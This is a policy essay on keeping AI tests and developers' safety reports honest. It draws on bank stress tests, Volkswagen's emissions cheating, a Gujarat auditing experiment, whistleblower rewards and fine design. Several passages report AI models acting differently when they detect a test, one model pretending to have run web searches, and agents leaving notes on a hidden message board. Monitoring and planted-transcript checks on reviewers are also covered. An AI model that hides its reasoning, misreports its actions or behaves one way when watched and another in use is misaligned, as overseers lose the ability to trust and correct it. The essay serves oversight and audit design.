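If a bank loses three times as much by failing the test as it gains by passing, it will hold a risky asset only when the chance of passing is at least 75 percent. It will therefore avoid some risky assets that would be good for society, such as one with a 60 percent chance. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, so that good assets pass more often. Leitner and Williams conclude that keeping the model secret is better than disclosing it fully whenever the regulator can set the pass mark freely, although disclosing part of it is sometimes better still. The conclusion reverses if banks differ widely and must all meet the same pass mark, because a test easy enough for cautious banks would let reckless ones take too much risk.

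The Fed has moved towards disclosure anyway. Banking groups sued in December 2024, claiming that the secret models broke administrative law and denied them due process, according to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The Fed released the models' equations, variables and coefficients alongside its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Its board adopted final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and major changes to the models. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes together to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra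 alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

Supporters of openness argue that companies should know the standard before officials hold them to it. Bowman (2025), the Fed's head of supervision, complains in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the old system left banks unable to plan and without a meaningful appeal. Guynn adds that much so-called gaming is just compliance, like driving at 74.9 where the limit is 75. He would ban specific tricks and punish banks that used them, but this works only for tricks officials have thought of and can detect.

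Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, objected to the proposals because he expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models understate (Barr, 2025). He also thinks banks will challenge only the parts of the models that are too harsh, so public comments will make the test steadily easier. And the Fed cannot take back the details once it has published them.

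Supporters of secrecy also cite the agency that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It had to publish its stress-test models for comment, was slow to update them, and got little warning from its tests before the 2008 crisis. Guynn blames the agency's weakness rather than the publication of its models. One case is not enough to show which explanation is right, and it is too early to know how banks will respond to the Fed's new rules.

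The argument for secrecy is stronger for an AI test's tasks than for its standard. A driving examiner tells learners which skills count but not which streets they will drive on. The body can publish the property it measures, the scoring rule, the test harness and the retired tasks, while withholding the current ones. If a developer disputes a result, an independent expert could inspect the tasks in confidence, which would meet most of the due-process objection. Barr's warning about irreversible disclosure applies even more strongly to AI, because future models may train on whatever the body publishes.

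Leitner and Williams's trade-off also depends on what happens to a developer that fails. Like a bank, a developer usually knows more about its product than officials do and may accept more risk than the public would. But if the body only records a bad score, the developer's loss from failing, c, is small apart from lost customers. A secret test is then unlikely to scare a company out of releasing a useful model, though it is also a weaker deterrent. The case for disclosure would be stronger if a licensing agency applied one pass mark to very different developers. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr would separate banks' capital requirements from their test results, much as this body would let another agency impose penalties for what a report reveals.

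### What road tests found at Volkswagen

Keeping test tasks secret does not help when a product can detect that it is being tested. The official emissions test runs a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and then switched on the full pollution controls.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. According to the researchers' 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on most routes, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

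The gap did not prove cheating, because cars pollute more on hills and in traffic. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The European Union has since added a road test. It initially allowed new types of car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later reduced this to 1.43. With a set tolerance, companies and officials know in advance how large a gap calls for an explanation.

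### Comparing AI tests with real use

The nearest equivalent for AI is a random sample of deployment logs. The developer would apply the same definition of misbehaviour and the same detection software to its tests and to real sessions, then send the body the counts. Officials would read a small part of the sample at the developer's office, with customers' personal details removed.

Comparing a model's breach rate in tests with its rate in real use can easily mislead, because most real sessions give the model no reason or opportunity to break a rule. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 0.2 percent of test runs and in 8 of 20,000 sampled real sessions, or 0.04 percent. If only 1,000 of those sessions resembled the situations in the test, and all 8 breaches happened there, the comparable rate is 0.8 percent, or four times the test rate. With so few breaches, the true rate could be anywhere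 from about 0.35 to 1.6 percent, which is still well above 0.2. Even with no breaches in those 1,000 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, which is also above the test rate.

Internal deployment needs its own sample of logs. A company's own agents may have access to code, training systems and credentials that customers' agents never get, and nobody outside the company can see what they do. Internal use is also the earliest chance to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, because staff often have a model before the public does. Reading internal logs raises fewer problems with customers' privacy, but more with trade secrets.

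Logs record only what has already happened, so the body also needs tests that resemble ordinary work. With permission, it could build each test from a real request. A coding test might use a company's messy program with an unfinished bug report, instead of a tidy puzzle whose instructions mention a score. Such tests cost more to write and are harder to mark, because ordinary work often has no single right answer.

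### Whether models notice realistic tests

The evidence so far suggests that realistic tests help, but most of it concerns what models say. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes tests built from real ChatGPT conversations. Researchers removed identifying details, deleted the last reply and had a newer model write its own. The models mentioned being tested much less often than in conventional tests. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched, a fault few test designers would have thought to look for.

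Anthropic tried a different approach in early 2026 with a new version of Petri, its tool in which one model plays the user and tries to provoke another into misbehaving. A filter catches steps in the scenario that look artificial. The company reported that models less often mentioned being tested, though they still did in some cases.

Both results could partly reflect models that recognised the test without mentioning it. The developers also did this research on their own models. Replaying a conversation is fairly easy, but replaying an agent's work is harder because the tester must also simulate every file, website and colleague the agent might consult. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests of chatbots, and models have improved since. The body most needs realism when it tests agents.

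Some dangers rarely arise in ordinary use. Few real conversations give a model the chance to steal its own weights, so a test for that has to invent one, and the model may then recognise that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. When they altered its internal signals, it behaved as if in real use, even when the instructions pointed to a test. This is promising, but they had trained the habit into the model themselves and so knew what to look for. A habit that a model picked up by accident might not respond in the same way.

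If tests look exactly like real work, a model may also learn to suspect that its real work is a test, and treat a real system as a practice one. Anthropic's models broke into real companies partly because they had been told that they were in a simulation. The body should therefore check behaviour in deployment even for models that never seem to notice a test.

### A published check on each measure

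Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks saturate and that their results carry unreported uncertainty. They want any standards body to state that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. The body could do this by publishing a one-page check with each measure. Here is one for the invented break-in test used on Heron 2 earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it predicts | How many newly discovered flaws in real software a model can exploit; correlation of 0.7 across nine models, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.93 |
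| What it does not yet predict | The number of incidents after release |
| Error | About 9 points either way for one model; 0.4 ability units on the link to the previous version |
| Age | Version 3, in use for 11 months; oldest task 26 months |
| Leakage | No gap between public and secret tasks beyond the one found in old models |
| Test against use | Cheating in 9% of apparent passes in the test and 12% in sampled internal work |
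| Signs that would retire it | Best models above 90%; an unexplained public-secret gap larger than its margin of error; more than a fifth of anchors becoming easier; no correlation with real flaws for two years |

The first row needs the most work. A test can be secret, new and precisely scored and still not predict any outcome that matters. The interval is wide because the comparison includes only nine models, so the body would have to repeat it as new models appear. Incidents are harder to predict than exploited flaws because they are rarer and also depend on how people use the model.

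The 90 percent limit follows from the Rasch formula. On tasks of difficulty 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to its score, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. On a test with 120 tasks, nobody could reliably tell a score of 95 percent from one of 98. The body should start writing harder tasks well before the best models reach the limit, so that it can run the old and new versions of the test together for a while.

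A test that misses a limit should be reviewed within a fixed time, not automatically deleted, because a fault in the logs or an unlucky sample can also cause a miss. Officials should set the limits before they see the year's scores. If they wait, developers will have a reason to defend the tests they did well on and call the others obsolete.

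## Checking that reports are true

Developers can misreport the results of even a valid test. To find out how often they do, the body has to compare some of their reports with evidence from other sources.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certification | Careless figures, and lies that an executive refuses to sign | Errors the signatory does not know about |
| Preserved logs | Figures that do not match the runs behind them | Runs that nobody logged; entries that were false from the start |
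| Random back-checks | Inflated scores and miscounts that affect many records | A single falsified record; incidents missing from every record |
| Records from cloud companies, customers and insurers | Unreported training runs; incidents that hurt an outsider | Events on the developer's own computers |
| Outside auditors | Breaches of the developer's own rules; weak monitoring | Anything the files and staff do not reveal, or the auditor prefers not to find |
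| Whistleblowers | Deliberate omissions | Failures that no employee has noticed |

Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify its financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires signatures from outside auditors, but its reporting and verification sections do not require the developer's own executives to sign. Requiring their signatures would give executives a reason to ask questions before a report goes out. It would not have helped much in July 2026, though. The OpenAI leaders handling a security incident did not know about the agents' message board, so they could have honestly certified a report that left it out.

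Officials can use the logs to recount the passes and failures themselves. The developer should take a digital fingerprint of each log when the run ends, because one taken at filing would not reveal earlier edits.

Outside records can make reporting more accurate, as tax data show. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 1 percent of wages, which employers report separately, but about 55 percent of income that few or no other parties report. Employers also withhold tax from wages, which accounts for some of the difference.

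A cloud company's bills could similarly reveal a training run that a developer never mentioned. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 40 percent of capacity, they perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above the American reporting threshold. At 25 percent, they perform 9.7 × 10^25, just below it. The body could therefore reasonably question the developer about the bill, but the bill wouldn't prove that the developer broke the law. Developers that own their data centres have no such bill, though their chip purchases and electricity use give a rougher estimate of how much computing they do.

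Customer complaints and insurance claims can reveal incidents that a developer did not report. For example, an insurer that paid a claim for a break-in in March has evidence against a developer that reported none that month. But a developer may prefer to pay the victim quietly. The statute would also have to require insurers and cloud companies to answer the body's questions.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

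The best evidence on keeping outside auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to choose and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors were presumably making the readings up.

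For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. The other 240 plants kept the old system and paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average.

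Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings in the first group. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

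Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, although several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties because it kept those for extreme violations.

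The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that evidence is based on timing rather than random assignment.

### Whether this would work for AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If AI had three qualified auditors and six developers, random assignment would achieve less, because every auditor would soon be assigned the same developers again and many of its staff might hope to work for them.

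Repeating a measurement is also harder. Two instruments at the same chimney should roughly agree, while an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Officials would need to know the normal variation before accusing a developer of misreporting. In the earlier example, Heron 2 passed between 57 and 63 tasks across the developer's five runs. A back-check score of 56 would mean little, but a score of 45 would need an explanation.

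The plants also had reason to believe the regulator would act on an honest report, because it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. A body that only publishes figures might get honest reports from AI auditors without making developers any safer.

Central payment and back-checks should transfer better than random assignment, because neither needs a large market. The body could do the back-checks itself or use a national laboratory that does no paid work for developers. Three auditors are too few to sort into quarters, but the body could pay a bonus to any auditor whose results fell within a fixed margin of the repeat measurements.

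### How many records to check

If a share r of records contains a fault and officials check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

For a fault in 5 percent of records, 59 checks give:

1 − 0.95^59 = 0.95

If 5 percent of a developer's records are faulty, checking 59 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. If only 1 percent are faulty, the same chance requires 299 checks. Both figures assume a large number of records and checkers who recognise every fault they see. If a developer files only 100 records and 5 are faulty, 45 checks are enough. If checkers miss half the faults in the records they check, the 5 percent case needs 119 checks instead of 59.

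Random checks work well against habitual misreporting but badly against a single important lie. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with a 20 percent chance of a back-check, has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one. But if a developer falsifies one record out of 500, a random sample of 59 will include it only 12 percent of the time. The body should therefore also check every record that affects a major decision, such as a score just below the line for costly safeguards. It should draw the random sample after the developer has filed, so that the developer can't prepare the chosen records more carefully.

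### When a false report pays

Suppose a company gains G from a false report, and officials detect it with probability p and impose a penalty F. If the company cares only about its average profit, misreporting does not pay when:

pF > G

Suppose a developer hides a bad test result, launches earlier and gains $100 million. For hiding the result to lose money on average, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection is 10 percent, or $200 million if it is 50 percent. The table gives the average cost of lying under the maximum fines in the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act.

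| Maximum fine | Total | Average cost at 10% detection | Average cost at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million |
| 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| 3% of a $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $600 million |

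If a lie has a 10 percent chance of being detected, only the last fine deters this developer. The daily fine would have to run for more than 1,000 days to deter it, or more than 200 days if the chance of detection were 50 percent. The European fine deters a developer only if its yearly turnover exceeds about $33 billion at a 10 percent chance of detection, or $6.7 billion at 50 percent. Smaller developers could therefore profit from lying even if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine, and it can impose less.

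The daily fine may also add up to less than expected. If a developer knowingly publishes a false release report, a court might decide that the violation continues until the developer corrects the report, or that it happened only on the day of publication, in which case the maximum fine is $1 million. The number of days is clearer when a developer never files a required incident report, because the failure continues each day.

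A developer caught filing a false report may lose more than the fine. After Cruise's 2023 crash, California suspended its permits for driverless cars, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension almost certainly cost Cruise more than the $1.5 million federal penalty. Customers may also leave, and investors may sue. But a legislature shouldn't rely on these losses to deter false reports, because they depend on how much attention a case attracts.

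It could instead set the fine as a multiple of the developer's gain, though the gain would be difficult to prove. Improving detection may be easier than imposing a billion-dollar fine. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent increases the average penalty as much as multiplying the fine by five, and courts can't reduce that chance on appeal.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of the American plans leave the choice of auditor with the developer, as Gujarat's old system did.

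| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | None yet; a bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | None yet; a bill |
| Illinois, yearly audit in the 2025 bill | Developer | Developer | Pending in June 2025 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No public rule | No public rule | None; company pledges |
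| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company | None; a voluntary accord |
| ARI blueprint, final phase | Developer chooses one, government assigns another | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | None; a proposal |

Under the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

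The bill's licensed verifiers, which assess only the very large developers, would face closer supervision. They would have to report at least every six months and send each report to officials and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not see the final version first and ask for a softer one. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

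The bill weakens these incentives by giving verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. People could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The verification section forbids verifiers from knowingly misleading officials but sets no fine for doing so, so the main risk to a dishonest verifier is losing its licence. Officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms hold one.

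*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would also use legal protection as an incentive, but for developers. It proposes that developers who voluntarily submit to oversight by government-authorised private bodies be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several such bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because a certificate that blocks expensive lawsuits gives developers a good reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

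*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. It says no healthy market for verifiers exists today, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Private verifiers could join them in each area of risk once the regulator certified that enough capacity existed there. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each area, one of them assigned by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The blueprint also limits how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer and requires verifiers to rotate. Gujarat already had rotation when its auditors were filing false reports, so the central fund and the government's own examinations probably matter more.

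Voluntary arrangements are moving faster than the bills. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators on site could see far more than a yearly auditor, including tests that the company abandons. But a company that can end the arrangement has influence over what the evaluators are willing to publish.

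The White House accord that six companies signed that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times) reports that the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether systems work as their designers intended.

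On December 3, the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

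Oddly, companies will be hiring auditors before they have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check. The companies seem aware of the gap. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards. If the industry writes those standards itself, an audit may show only that a company met a test it helped to set. The deadline also has no legal force, because the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

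### Employees who report their employer

An employee may already know which files an auditor should ask for. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Financial rewards seemed to help, since employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

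The Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same incentive would be weak under most AI laws. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be much less than an AI engineer would lose in salary and shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. A statute should void such terms for reports to the body and set a minimum reward that does not depend on the fine.

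California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who found agents leaving notes in a package store might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Contractors also need protection, since they often run tests.

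An anonymous source is easy to identify when only five people have seen a log. The body should therefore accept reports directly and, before questioning the company, look for the same facts in records it could have requested anyway. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so a tip should start an inquiry but not count as proof.

### Whether harsh penalties discourage honesty

One objection to heavy fines is that fear of them will lead companies to hide more incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $15 million in fines and $5 million in lost business. Hiding it carries a 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine, an average cost of $10 million, so hiding is cheaper. If Congress doubles both fines, reporting costs $35 million and hiding costs $20 million on average, so the developer saves $15 million by hiding the incident instead of $10 million.

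The law can meet this objection by punishing concealment separately from disclosed failure, instead of raising every penalty together. If it waived the $15 million fine for a prompt and complete report, reporting would cost $5 million and hiding would still cost $10 million. ARI proposes a version of this for its reports on automated AI research. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for errors they corrected in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. As in aviation, repeat offenders should not qualify for the waiver, because a company could otherwise save money on safety and avoid the fine by reporting each failure.

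A developer whose reviewers read transcripts carelessly could still escape this, because it cannot conceal an incident it never found. American airport security tests its screeners by adding images of fake weapons to real X-ray scans, and the body could test reviewers in the same way. Officials would plant transcripts of realistic misbehaviour among the developer's own and count how many the reviewers caught.

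If the reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted cases, they would probably be missing about two in five real ones. A developer that reviewed all its transcripts and reported 12 incidents would then have had about 20, or roughly 17 to 26 given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone. The estimate depends on how realistic the planted cases are, since reviewers may catch crude fakes and still miss a subtle escape. If the catch rate is low, the body should order the developer to improve its monitoring, and fine it if it ignores the order.
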